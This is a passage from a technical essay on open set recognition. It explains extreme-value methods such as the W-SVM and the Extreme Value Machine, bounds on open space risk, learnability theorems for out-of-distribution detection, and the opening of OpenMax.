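### A gate and two calibrated scores

The W-SVM, which Scheirer and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies EVT to the scores of support vector machines. For each known class it trains two of them, both with kernels that fade with distance. A one-class SVM learns from examples of that class alone, and a binary SVM learns to separate the class from the other known classes. Geng and colleagues set out what happens to a new input:

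1. The one-class SVM acts as a gate. If its estimated probability for the class does not exceed 0.001, the system rules the class out.
2. The binary SVM computes a score. A Weibull fitted to scores of the class's own examples converts this into a probability that the input belongs to the class.
3. A reverse Weibull fitted to scores of examples from the other classes converts the same score into a probability that the input is not one of those.
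4. The system multiplies the two probabilities and picks the class with the largest product. If that product is below a second threshold, the answer is "unknown".

If an input's two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 and 0.5 for "dog", the products are 0.72 and 0.15, so the system chooses "cat". Scheirer and colleagues recommended setting the second threshold to half the openness of the problem. With 15 classes in training and 26 in testing, openness is 14% and the threshold is 0.07, so the system would have accepted "dog" at 0.15 if no other class had scored higher. Geng and colleagues point out that openness is usually unknown in practice. They also question using one threshold for every class, since some classes may be much more spread out than others.

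The gate makes the acceptance region finite. A fitted Weibull curve rises with the score, so thresholding the calibrated probability is equivalent to thresholding the binary SVM's raw score. That score can stay high arbitrarily far from the data if the bias term is positive. PISVM, introduced in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014), calibrates the same kind of score without a gate, so its acceptance region can be infinite. The Weibull step helps put the scores of different classes on a common scale.

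*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) tested the W-SVM on KDDCUP'99, an old collection of network connections labelled by type of attack. Some attack types appear only in its test set. The paper compared the W-SVM with an ordinary SVM using Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn scores into probabilities. When neither system could answer "unknown", the ordinary SVM was right on 91.1% of connections and the W-SVM on 90.1%. With rejection allowed, both reached 91.5%.

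That tie is largely due to the mix of inputs, more than 95% of which came from known classes. Cruz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on known and unknown connections separately and varied the weight on each. The W-SVM took the lead once unknown connections carried about 7% of the weight, and its lead grew as that weight increased. They regard the experiment as a check on the theory, because the data no longer resemble a modern network. In their proposed use, the system would defer by blocking an "unknown" connection until a security expert had reviewed and labelled it.

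### A fading score around every example

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) dispenses with the SVMs and works on distances in feature space. Rudd and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Take one training example, say a cat, and measure its distance to every training example of another class.
2. Halve each distance. Half the distance from a cat to a dog is where a boundary midway between them would fall.
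3. Keep the $\tau$ smallest half-distances. This group is the tail, and $\tau$ is the tail size.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the tail, which gives a scale $\lambda$ and a shape $\kappa$ for this particular cat.
5. Repeat for every training example, then discard redundant ones.

The probability that a new input at distance $d$ belongs with this cat is then

$$\Psi(d)=e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

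the fitted chance that the boundary lies farther out than $d$. A class's score is the highest such value among its remaining examples. The EVM gives the input the label of the highest-scoring class, or answers "unknown" if that score is below a threshold $\delta$. A variant averages the few highest values for each class, which improved accuracy by only 1–2%.

An example is redundant, or covered, if another example of its class gives it an inclusion probability of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest set of examples that covers a class is computationally hard, so the EVM works greedily, at each step keeping the example that covers the most uncovered ones. Rudd and colleagues call the kept examples extreme vectors. Outliers cover few neighbours, so the procedure adds them late or never.

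The threshold translates directly into a distance. The EVM accepts an input on the strength of this cat if

$$e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}\ge\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\left(\frac{d}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\le-\ln\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d\le\lambda(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa}.$$

So each extreme vector has a ball around it, and the acceptance region is the union of the balls. With a scale of 2, the radius is:

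| Shape $\kappa$ | Radius at $\delta=0.5$ | Radius at $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 2.23 |

The choice of threshold moves the boundary a lot when the shape parameter is small but hardly at all when it is large, because a large shape makes the score drop almost like a step. At a threshold of $\delta=1/e$ (about 0.37), the radius equals $\lambda$ whatever the shape, and any lower threshold makes it larger than $\lambda$.

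A finite number of balls has a finite volume, as the CAP theorem requires, with or without the Weibull formula. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016), which shares authors with the EVM paper, includes a proof that a threshold on a sum of Gaussian bumps around the training points also limits open space risk. The Weibull fit gives each example its own width and steepness, which mattered in testing. When Rudd and colleagues fixed the shape at 1 or at 2 (where $\Psi$ is itself a Gaussian bump), the EVM recognised letters very poorly.

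### Letters and photographs

The letter test, OLETTER, describes each letter image with 16 numbers. Rudd and colleagues picked 15 letters at random as known classes, added up to 11 others at test time, and repeated this 20 times. The W-SVM scored slightly higher than the EVM on F-measure, and both scores fell much less than those of the other methods as unknown letters were added. The EVM kept fewer than half of the training examples, and its stored model, measured relative to the training set, was about a tenth the size of the SVM-based ones.

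The rejection threshold in this test was half the openness, as for the W-SVM. It therefore depended on how many classes the test contained, a number that a deployed system wouldn't have. With no unknown letters, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so the EVM accepts everything.

The second test used photographs from ImageNet, each reduced to 4,096 features by AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Training began with 50 classes and added 50 at a time until there were 200. At each step, the test set included up to 200 unknown classes. The EVM beat nearest non-outlier, Bendale and Boult's method that uses a ball around each class mean, on accuracy and F-measure at every point, and the gap widened as classes were added. The EVM's accuracy rose as the test became more open, which Rudd and colleagues attributed to how well it rejects inputs.

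The EVM gave poor results on these features with Euclidean (straight-line) distance, so Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. They cite earlier work showing that Euclidean distance compares individual points badly in high-dimensional spaces. Nearest non-outlier worked reasonably with Euclidean distance but rejected nearly everything with cosine similarity, so each method ran with the measure that suited it.

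Switching to cosine similarity weakens the geometric guarantee. The vectors (3, 1) and (300, 100) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible. An EVM that accepts everything within some angle of a training example therefore accepts a cone of infinite volume in the original feature space. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of feature vectors, a useful signal because Dhamija and colleagues found that unknown inputs have shorter ones.

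### How many points make a tail?

Rudd and colleagues chose the tail size by cross-class validation, treating some training classes as unknown and keeping the size that handled them best. They settled on 75 points for the letters, or 0.5% of the 15,000 training examples, and 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of the 64,817 examples in the first batch.

They admit that it is surprising to call half the data extreme. They argue that a class in a space with more dimensions can meet its neighbours in more directions, so more of its points lie near its boundary. Dividing the ImageNet tail by 4,096 dimensions and 50 classes gives 0.17 points per dimension per class, and they report the same figure for the letters. But dividing the letter tail of 75 points by 16 dimensions and the 15 known letters gives 0.31. Using all 26 letters instead gives 0.18, which is close to the published figure, but the rule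 still rests on only two data sets.

Statistical theory offers little support for such a large tail. In the limit theorems that Vignotto and Engelke use for their own method, the number of tail points grows with the sample, but their share of the sample shrinks to zero.

They also argue that the EVM relies on the wrong theorem. Fisher-Tippett describes how the minimum varies from one sample to the next, but each training cat has only one nearest neighbour in another class. The EVM fits its Weibull to the $\tau$ nearest neighbours as though each were the minimum of a separate sample. A second theorem covers the values beyond a cut-off within a single sample, and its limit is a different family, the generalised Pareto distribution.

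The acceptance region depends greatly on how many of the nearest examples are used to fit the tail. Suppose a training example of a cat is surrounded by 100 examples of other classes, with half-distances spread evenly from 0 to 100. Fitting a Weibull by maximum likelihood to the nearest 10 gives a scale of about 5.5 and, at a threshold of 0.05, an acceptance radius of about 11. Fitting it to the nearest 50 gives a scale of about 28 and a radius of about 54. The larger ball contains around 27 of the 100 examples from other classes, while the smaller one contains 5. Inputs near those examples can still be assigned to the correct class, because the other classes have their own scores, but an unknown input anywhere in the larger ball gets a known label.

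Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that EVT "provides no principled means of selecting the tail size" and that this setting accounts for most of the variation in the EVM's performance. Jain and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with SVM scores. Moving from a 5% tail to a 20% tail could change recognition accuracy by 15–20%, and some models did best with the smaller tail while others needed the larger one. They found cross-validation unstable for choosing the tail size, although the EVM later used a version of it.

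Their own remedy was to base the tail size on the number of support vectors, the training examples that define an SVM's boundary. PISVM uses 1.5 times the number in the class, with a minimum of three points. Any multiplier from 1.25 to 2.5 worked about equally well. In their letter experiments, support vectors made up between 19% and 59% of the data, depending on the class and trial, so no fixed percentage would have matched that share. However, the rule needs a trained SVM, and the multiplier comes from experiment.

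*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) adds another setting by replacing the factor of one half in the EVM's half-distances with an adjustable multiplier. Rescaling a distance doesn't change the distribution family, so the smallest values still follow a Weibull, but the acceptance radius grows or shrinks in proportion to the multiplier. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), which identifies radio transmitters by their signals, presents EVT as a way to avoid setting thresholds by hand. However, a person still has to choose the tail size, and methods like the EVM still use a probability threshold. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2020) describes that threshold as a slider between rejecting known images and accepting unknown ones.

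### Margins between known classes

The most serious objection that Vignotto and Engelke raise is that the EVM sets the radius around a class using distances to the other training classes. If the training cats are at +3 on a line and the dogs at −3, the half-distances are about 3, so we can take $\lambda=3$ and $\kappa=3$. At a threshold of 0.05 the radius is 4.3, so the EVM accepts cats out to +7.3 and rejects an airplane at +10. If the developer had trained on trucks at −37 instead of dogs, the half-distances would be about 20 and the radius 29, and the EVM would accept the airplane as a cat even though neither the cats nor the airplane had moved.

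The EVM therefore assigns a large region to a known class that is far from the others, on the assumption that unknown classes will be just as far away. Vignotto and Engelke tested this with three known classes, each a cluster of points in the plane, and a fourth, unknown cluster. The unknown cluster was clearly separate, but it was closer to one known class than the other known classes were. The EVM reached an AUROC of 0.853 on this easy problem, while two methods that Vignotto and Engelke developed scored 0.997 and 0.999.

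The simpler of the two, the GEV classifier, pools all the known classes and records each training example's distance to its nearest neighbour in the pool. It fits a Weibull to those distances and rejects a new input at distance $d$ from its nearest training example if

$$e^{-(d/\sigma)^{\kappa}}<\alpha.$$

This is the EVM's formula applied to different distances. Here the scale $\sigma$ reflects how closely the known examples are packed, so distant trucks would not enlarge the region accepted as cats. With $\sigma=1$, $\kappa=2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the cut-off distance is 1.73. The threshold $\alpha$ is also roughly the share of known inputs that the classifier will reject, whereas an EVM threshold of 0.05 can't be interpreted that way.

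The other method, the GPD classifier, examines the distances from the new input to the training data. It computes a statistic from the smallest distances and multiplies it by the number of dimensions. The result should be close to −1 if known inputs can occur at that spot and close to 0 if they can't. A second check rejects inputs in places where known inputs are possible but very rare.

On the letters, the GPD classifier did best, and all three EVT methods did better than a one-class SVM. Vignotto and Engelke also used thyroid records, with healthy patients as the only known class and sick patients as the unknowns. The EVM can't run on these data because it needs half-distances to other known classes, and there is only one known class. The GPD classifier had the highest AUROC, at 0.931, but the one-class SVM, which uses no extreme value theory, scored 0.912 and beat the GEV classifier's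 0.897.

Researchers still fit Weibulls. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2023) follows OpenMax in using one to calibrate a deep network's scores after training. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024), a survey for communications engineers, covers the EVM and the GEV classifier. It repeats the broad claim that the extreme scores of any recognition task follow a Weibull or reversed Weibull, depending on how the data are bounded.

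*A Survey of Stealth Malware* states more carefully what the theorems cover. They describe the tail of a class when its outliers, such as an odd-looking cat, are rare products of the process that generates its ordinary members. Previously unseen classes come from some other process, so the theorems do not describe them.

Cross-class validation doesn't supply the missing information about unknown classes, because it holds out classes the developer already had. Vignotto and Engelke warn that tuning on such classes can mislead, since known classes carry no information about unknown ones. With a scale of 2 and a shape of 3, the EVM gives any input at distance 1 from a training cat an inclusion probability of 0.88. A lynx at that distance also gets 0.88, and would even if half the inputs there after deployment were lynxes.

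## What does the bound say about the chance of a mistake?

To turn the volume of an acceptance region into a chance of error, a designer needs to know something about the density of the unknown inputs, which is the amount of their probability in each unit of volume. Call this density $q(x)$, and let $A$ be the part of open space that the classifier accepts. If $q$ never exceeds some number $M$, the chance that a random unknown input lands in $A$ is

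$$\Pr(x\in A)=\int_A q(x)\,dx\;\le\;\int_A M\,dx=M\times\mathrm{vol}(A).$$

Scheirer and colleagues' definition of open space risk includes the volume but not $M$. Without $M$, we can't infer anything from the volume about how often mistakes happen.

### Spread out or clustered

In the earlier two-dimensional example, training cats fill a disc of radius 1 and the classifier accepts everything out to radius 2. The accepted part of open space is a ring of area $3\pi$. If the whole feature space is a disc of radius 17.3 with the same centre, its area is about $300\pi$ and the ring takes up 1% of it. The table shows how many unknown inputs the classifier accepts if they spread evenly over one of four areas.

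| Where the unknown inputs fall | $M$ | Bound, $M\times\mathrm{vol}(A)$ | Accepted in open space | Accepted among the training cats | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole space | 0.001 | 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| A disc of radius 3 around the cats | 0.035 | 33% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| The ring itself | 0.106 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The disc of radius 1 | 0.318 | 300% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

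The open space risk is 0.75 in every row because it depends only on the classifier and the training data, but the share of wrong answers varies. If one input in ten is unknown and the classifier labels every known input correctly, 0.15% of its answers are wrong in the first row and 4.7% in the second.

The bound is easier to interpret if we replace $M$ with a concentration factor, which is the highest density of the unknown inputs divided by the density they would have if they were spread evenly over the feature space. The chance that an unknown input falls in open space and is accepted is at most this factor times the share of the feature space that is accepted open space. The factor is 1 in the first row, which is equivalent to assuming the principle of indifference, and 33 in the second. With a factor of 33, the bound guarantees a chance below 5% only if accepted open space takes up no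 more than about 0.15% of the feature space.

Without a limit on $M$, the chance of a mistake can be 1 however thin the ring is, because every unknown input might lie inside it. Only an acceptance region with no open points is safe against every distribution, and zero volume is not enough. If the classifier also accepted every point on a line far from the cats, the line would have no area and so add nothing to the open space risk, but all the airplanes might lie on it.

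In the fourth row, the unknown inputs are among the training cats. The classifier accepts all of them, and none counts towards open space risk. Shrinking the acceptance region to radius 1 would reduce the risk to zero, but the classifier would still accept them all. In the second row, the same change would cut false acceptances from 44% to 11%. To bound every false acceptance, a designer has to multiply $M$ by the whole accepted volume, including the part close to the training data.

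The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the region. If the cats filled a disc of radius 10 and the classifier accepted everything out to radius 20, the open space risk would still be 0.75. But the accepted open area and the bound for any given $M$ would both be 100 times as large.

### The same decisions with a different risk

Suppose the known data fill the interval from 0 to 1 and a classifier accepts everything from 0 to 2. Half of the accepted length is open space, so the 2013 ratio is 1/2 and the 2019 ratio is 1. If the developer records the cube of the feature instead, the known data still fill the interval from 0 to 1, but the acceptance region runs from 0 to 8, and 7 of those 8 units are open. The 2013 ratio rises to 7/8 and the 2019 ratio to 7, even though the classifier accepts and rejects exactly the same inputs.

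Raising the feature to the power $k$ gives a 2013 ratio of $1-2^{-k}$, which is 0.999 for the tenth power and 0.29 for the square root. A developer could therefore report almost any risk between 0 and 1 for this classifier without changing any of its decisions. Bendale and Boult considered uniform stretching, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Cubing changes the ratio because it stretches some parts of the line more than others, as the layers of a neural network also do.

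The bound on the probability changes too, although the probability itself doesn't. Suppose the unknown inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 11, so their density is 0.1. The accepted open interval has length 1, so the bound is 10%, which is also the true chance. After cubing, the highest density is 0.033, at 1, and the accepted open interval has length 7. The bound is now 23%, while the true chance is still 10%. The inequality holds in both cases, but a volume is informative only alongside a density in the same coordinates.

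### Can a system learn to reject from known data alone?

A cap on density is one assumption that makes false acceptances predictable. Learning theorists have looked for others using the idea of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A task is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for any error margin $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, needs only a finite sample to come within $\epsilon$ of the best available rule with probability at least $1-\delta$. In ordinary classification, the same sample size can work for every distribution of inputs because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, which is no longer true when the test inputs include unknown classes.

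In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, extended the definition to systems that must reject unknown inputs after training only on known ones. If $\alpha$ is the share of unknown inputs after deployment, a rule $h$ has the risk

$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error rate on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the rate at which it accepts unknown ones. To count as learnable, the task must have an algorithm whose risk approaches the best possible for every pair of known and unknown distributions in some collection.

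They proved that this is impossible if the collection contains every pair, including pairs that overlap. Suppose half of the cats and half of the unknown inputs land on the same spot, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are unknown, accepting the spot gives an error rate of $\alpha/2$ and rejecting it gives $(1-\alpha)/2$. When 10% of inputs are unknown, these rates are 0.05 for accepting and 0.45 for rejecting. When 90% are unknown, they are swapped. The algorithm has to choose without knowing $\alpha$ because its training data contain only cats.

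Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on straight lines. The risk of any one rule changes along a straight line as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The lowest achievable risk in the example rises to 0.25 at $\alpha=1/2$ and then falls, so no single rule can match it at every $\alpha$. More training data don't remove the bend. In their simulations, a detector's risk followed a straight line with 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 training examples.

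The argument depends on $\alpha$ being unknown. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that an algorithm that knows $\alpha$ in advance can succeed on some overlapping distributions. But in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a similar impossibility for AUROC, a measure of success that does not depend on $\alpha$. The reason is that the best ranking for one distribution of unknown inputs can be wrong for another. They regard near unknowns, which closely resemble known classes, as a likely case of overlap, and they leave open when a system can learn to detect them.

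Their second impossibility theorem covers distributions with disjoint supports, which roughly means that known and unknown inputs occur in regions that don't overlap. It applies to families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, and networks of a fixed size generally have one. Rejection is still unlearnable for such a family if the family can accept infinitely many points and contains, for every point, some rule that rejects it.

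### Conditions that escape the impossibility theorems

Fang and colleagues show that when the supports are disjoint, a large enough fully connected network can learn rejection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In the finite case, an algorithm can accept the inputs it has already seen and reject the rest, since a large enough sample will contain nearly all the common ones. Digital images form a finite set, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible values, so the theorem is of little practical help with photographs.

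Another exception applies when the feature space is bounded and the known inputs can follow only a finite number of distributions. Rejection is then learnable if and only if, for each of those distributions, a single rule comes close to the best possible result on known inputs and on every kind of unknown input that might accompany them.

In the condition closest to open space risk, Fang and colleagues mix known and unknown inputs in equal parts and require the mixture's density to lie between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in a space of finite volume. Since unknown inputs make up half of the mixture, their own density is at most $2b$, which serves as the cap $M$. Fang and colleagues also require at least one rule in a classifier family of limited flexibility to make no mistakes.

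Under these conditions, minimising accepted volume is a sound strategy. Let $K$ be the region that the perfect rule accepts.

1. Among the rules that accept all the training data, choose the one with the smallest accepted volume.
2. With enough training data, this rule rejects at most a share $\epsilon$ of known inputs.
3. Only known inputs occur in $K$, so their density there is at least $2/b$. The part of $K$ that the chosen rule rejects therefore has a volume of at most $\epsilon b/2$.
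4. The chosen rule accepts no more volume than the perfect rule. The volume it accepts outside $K$ is therefore no larger than the volume it rejects inside $K$, which is at most $\epsilon b/2$.
5. Multiplying by the density cap $2b$ shows that it accepts at most a share $b^2\epsilon$ of unknown inputs.

With $b=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is 4%. The argument depends on the lower limit on density, which means that some kind of input occurs everywhere, so any place without known inputs must contain unknown ones. That is hard to believe of raw pixels, since most arrangements of pixels look like static and no camera would produce them.

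### Why disjoint classes are not enough

The theorem on disjoint supports relies on limits to the family of classifiers. Garov and Chaudhuri removed those limits and allowed acceptance regions of any shape. They also dropped the requirement of uniform learning, that one sample size work for every distribution in the collection. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm can draw as many examples as it needs, and that number may depend on the distribution. They proved that disjoint supports don't guarantee even non-uniform learning.

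The proof compares two situations that are hard to distinguish from a finite sample. In the first, the cats are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. In the second, a tiny gap in that interval contains no cats, and all the unknown inputs sit at one point $y$ inside the gap. If the gap is one millionth wide and the algorithm receives 1,000 cats from the first situation, the chance that none of them falls in the gap is at least 99.9%.

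Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected risk at or below $\lambda$ in every situation with disjoint supports.

1. In the second situation, accepting $y$ means accepting every unknown input, which costs $\alpha$. The algorithm can therefore accept $y$ with a probability of at most $\lambda/\alpha$.
2. The samples from the first situation look the same, so nearly the same limit holds there. Making the gap smaller removes the difference.
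3. This is true for every $y$ in the interval. On average, the algorithm accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of the cats in the first situation, and rejects the rest.
4. Its risk there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$. This can't exceed $\lambda$, and rearranging gives $\lambda\ge\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

If 10% of inputs are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below 0.09. Accepting every input requires no training and has a risk of 0.10.

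The construction also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that rejection is learnable if the classifier family is simple enough for ordinary learning and always contains a rule that does nearly as well as possible on both known and unknown inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a family with a VC dimension of only 1, in which each rule accepts the whole interval from 0 to 1 except a single point.

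### A gap of known width

In that proof, unknown inputs can be arbitrarily close to known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri next assume that every unknown input is more than some distance $\tau$ from the support of the known inputs, and that the designer knows $\tau$.

They propose a general procedure for avoiding false acceptances. Given a training sample $S$, consider every pair of known and unknown distributions $D=(D_{\text{in}},D_{\text{out}})$ that satisfies the assumptions and could have produced the sample. Accept a point only if none of these pairs has unknown inputs there:

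$$\mathcal{B}(S)=\bigcap_{D:\;S\subseteq\,\mathrm{supp}(D_{\text{in}})}\mathrm{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^c.$$

Here "supp" means support, and the superscript $c$ means everything outside a set. If the assumptions are true, the real pair is among those considered, so the procedure never accepts an unknown input.

When the only assumption is the gap $\tau$, we can work out which points the procedure accepts:

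- Take a point within $\tau$ of a training example. The example belongs to the support of the known inputs, so no allowed pair has unknown inputs that close to it. The procedure accepts the point.
- Take a point $x$ farther than $\tau$ from every training example. In one allowed pair, known inputs occur only at the training examples and unknown inputs occur only at $x$. That pair could have produced the sample, so the procedure rejects the point.

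The acceptance region is therefore exactly the union of closed balls of radius $\tau$ around the training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri introduce these balls as a relaxation of the procedure, but the relaxation is identical to the original when the collection contains every pair with the required gap.

With training cats at 1, 2 and 4 on a line and $\tau=0.5$, the procedure accepts everything from 0.5 to 2.5 and from 3.5 to 4.5. It rejects a new cat at 3, because the sample is as consistent with unknown inputs there as with cats. If the training data had included a cat at 3, the procedure would accept everything from 0.5 to 4.5.

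Bendale and Boult's open space begins at a distance $r$ from the training examples. If $\tau = r$, the procedure accepts every point outside open space and no point inside it. This justifies the open-space rule without using volume or density. The rule is safe when $r$ is at most $\tau$, and of these values $r = \tau$ rejects the fewest known inputs. If $r$ is greater than $\tau$, some allowed distribution puts every unknown input inside the acceptance region.

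The only remaining errors are rejections of known inputs, and more training data reduce them. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the support of the known data has a diameter below $R$ in an $n$-dimensional space. They divide the area around it into roughly $C=(2\sqrt{n}R/\tau)^n$ cubes, each with a diagonal of $\tau$. One training example in a cube is enough for the procedure to accept the whole cube. Cubes that each contain less than a share $\epsilon/C$ of the known inputs contain less than $\epsilon$ between them, so it is safe to ignore them. A sample of $N$ examples misses any particular one of the fuller cubes with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon N/C}$, and misses at least one of them with probability at most $Ce^{-\epsilon N/C}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

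$$N=\frac{C}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}.$$

The paper prints $\ln(C/\epsilon)$ in the last step, but its inequality leads to $\ln(C/\delta)$. In two dimensions, with $R=5$, $\tau=1$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, there are 200 cubes and the formula requires about 33,000 examples. Adding a third dimension raises the requirement to 1.2 million examples.

Without a limit on $R$, no fixed sample size is enough. For any $N$, there could be $3N$ isolated spots spaced $2\tau$ apart, with known inputs at $2N$ and unknown inputs at $N$. A sample of $N$ examples covers at most half of the known spots, and the algorithm can't distinguish the rest from the unknown ones. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the algorithm's expected risk is then at least the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$ for some arrangement of the spots. Non-uniform learning is still possible, because an algorithm that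 keeps sampling will eventually cover nearly all of any one distribution.

In practice, $\tau$ is hard to find because it depends on inputs that have not appeared yet, so we can't learn it from the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri argue that a gap usually exists when known and unknown inputs differ in meaning or style, or in the feature space of a suitably trained network. That is plausible for cats and airplanes, but less so for cats and lynxes. However, these theorems consider the worst distribution in each collection, and at least outside security, nobody picks real unknown inputs to defeat a detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that average-case results might be more favourable.

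### When distance is the wrong test

Other assumptions can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider unknown inputs whose density cannot change too abruptly, a property named Hölder continuity:

$$|q(x)-q(y)|\le L\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}.$$

If the supports are disjoint, $q$ is zero at every known input, so it is at most $Lr^{\gamma}$ within distance $r$ of one. The accepted region is made up of balls of radius $r$ around the training examples, so the chance of accepting an unknown input is at most $Lr^{\gamma}$ times the region's volume. With $L=\gamma=1$, a radius of 0.1 and an accepted area of 2, this chance is at most 20%. A radius of 0.01 with the same area would limit it to 2%, but covering that area with such small balls would require far more training examples.

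Under a different assumption, the best rule doesn't use distance from the training examples. Suppose the designer knows that the support of the known inputs is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If it is also disjoint from the support of the unknown inputs, the zero-risk procedure accepts the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region containing all of them. With training cats at 0 and 10 on a line, it accepts an input at 5, while an open-space rule with a radius of 1 rejects it. Under these assumptions, that rejection is a mistake because only known inputs can occur at 5. Distance from the training data is a reason to reject an input only if the designer has grounds to think that some distance separates unknown inputs from known ones.

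### Learning from contaminated data

All these results assume that the developer has no examples of unknown inputs. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) obtained a different guarantee in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* by using unlabelled data that include some unknown inputs. Their motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects. The scientists have a sample containing only known species, a new, unlabelled catch that also includes other species, called aliens, and a reasonable estimate of the share of aliens in the catch, $\alpha$. The system defers by raising an alarm, and a scientist then examines the specimen.

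The method starts with any anomaly detector trained on the clean data, which gives stranger inputs higher scores. For a threshold $t$, let $F_0(t)$ be the share of known inputs with scores of at most $t$, and let $F_a(t)$ and $F_m(t)$ be the same for the aliens and for the mixed catch. The catch is a mixture of known species and aliens, so $F_m=(1-\alpha)F_0+\alpha F_a$, and therefore

$$F_a(t)=\frac{F_m(t)-(1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}.$$

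Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated without labelling any aliens. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, and at some threshold 80% of the clean sample and 72.5% of the catch score no higher. Then $F_a=(0.725-0.72)/0.1=0.05$, so flagging every score above this threshold detects 95% of the aliens but also flags 20% of the known insects. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed aliens is at most a target $q$, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

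Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors. If the measured share of the catch were 73.5% instead of 72.5%, the estimate of missed aliens would jump from 5% to 15%. This is why the required sample is large. Liu and colleagues prove that the system will catch at least a share $1-q-\epsilon$ of aliens, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if both samples contain more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

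inputs. For $q$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ all equal to 0.05, the guarantee is a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. It requires about 7,900 inputs in each sample if half of the catch is alien, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if only a hundredth is.

The formula is pessimistic about how much data is needed. One experiment used artificial data with 1% aliens and a target detection rate of 98%. Samples of 10,000 inputs gave an average detection rate of 93%. The theorem would have required samples of about 6.4 million to guarantee the rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. With samples of 100, the average rate fell to 71%, so rare aliens cause trouble in small samples.

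An upper limit on $\alpha$ can replace its exact value, provided that aliens tend to score higher than known inputs, but this causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated $\alpha$ by 0.002 to 0.01, detection rates rose by 1 to 5 percentage points and false alarm rates rose by 1 to 34 points. Their later paper, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), tests ways of estimating $\alpha$ from the data when no upper limit is known. Several gave usable results, but an estimate that is too low can void the guarantee.

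This guarantee avoids several weaknesses of open space risk. It depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would change nothing. It also counts aliens that land among the known data. The detector's quality affects only the false alarms. If a useless detector gives aliens and known insects the same range of scores, catching 95% of the aliens also raises an alarm for 95% of the known insects. On real datasets other than images, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. Liu and colleagues point out that the 1-vs-set machine and the W-SVM don't let users directly control the share of aliens detected.

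The guarantee requires future aliens to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled catch, although their share of the inputs may change. Liu and colleagues therefore rule it out for adversarial settings, in which someone may choose inputs to get past the detector. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a beetle that first reached the river the following summer. The rule that accepts only balls of radius $\tau$ around known insects would still reject that beetle if it fell outside all of them.

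## Does the bound survive when a neural network learns the space?

The geometric guarantees so far assume a fixed feature space. But in a deep network, the training that separates cats from dogs also determines where images of airplanes and lynxes fall in that space. In 2016, Bendale and Boult tried to extend open space risk to such networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax step. Engineers still adapt the method; *C$^2$T-OpenMax* (2026), for example, uses a version of it to recognise WiFi devices by their radio signals.

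### Moving part of the score to "unknown"

OpenMax works on the activation vector, the list of scores (one per class) that a trained network computes just before softmax. Bendale and Boult expected each class to have a typical pattern of scores. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark should also raise the scores for great white sharks and whales, but leave the score for baseballs low.

Two steps prepare the system, and the rest apply to each new input:

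1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training photographs that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those photographs lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
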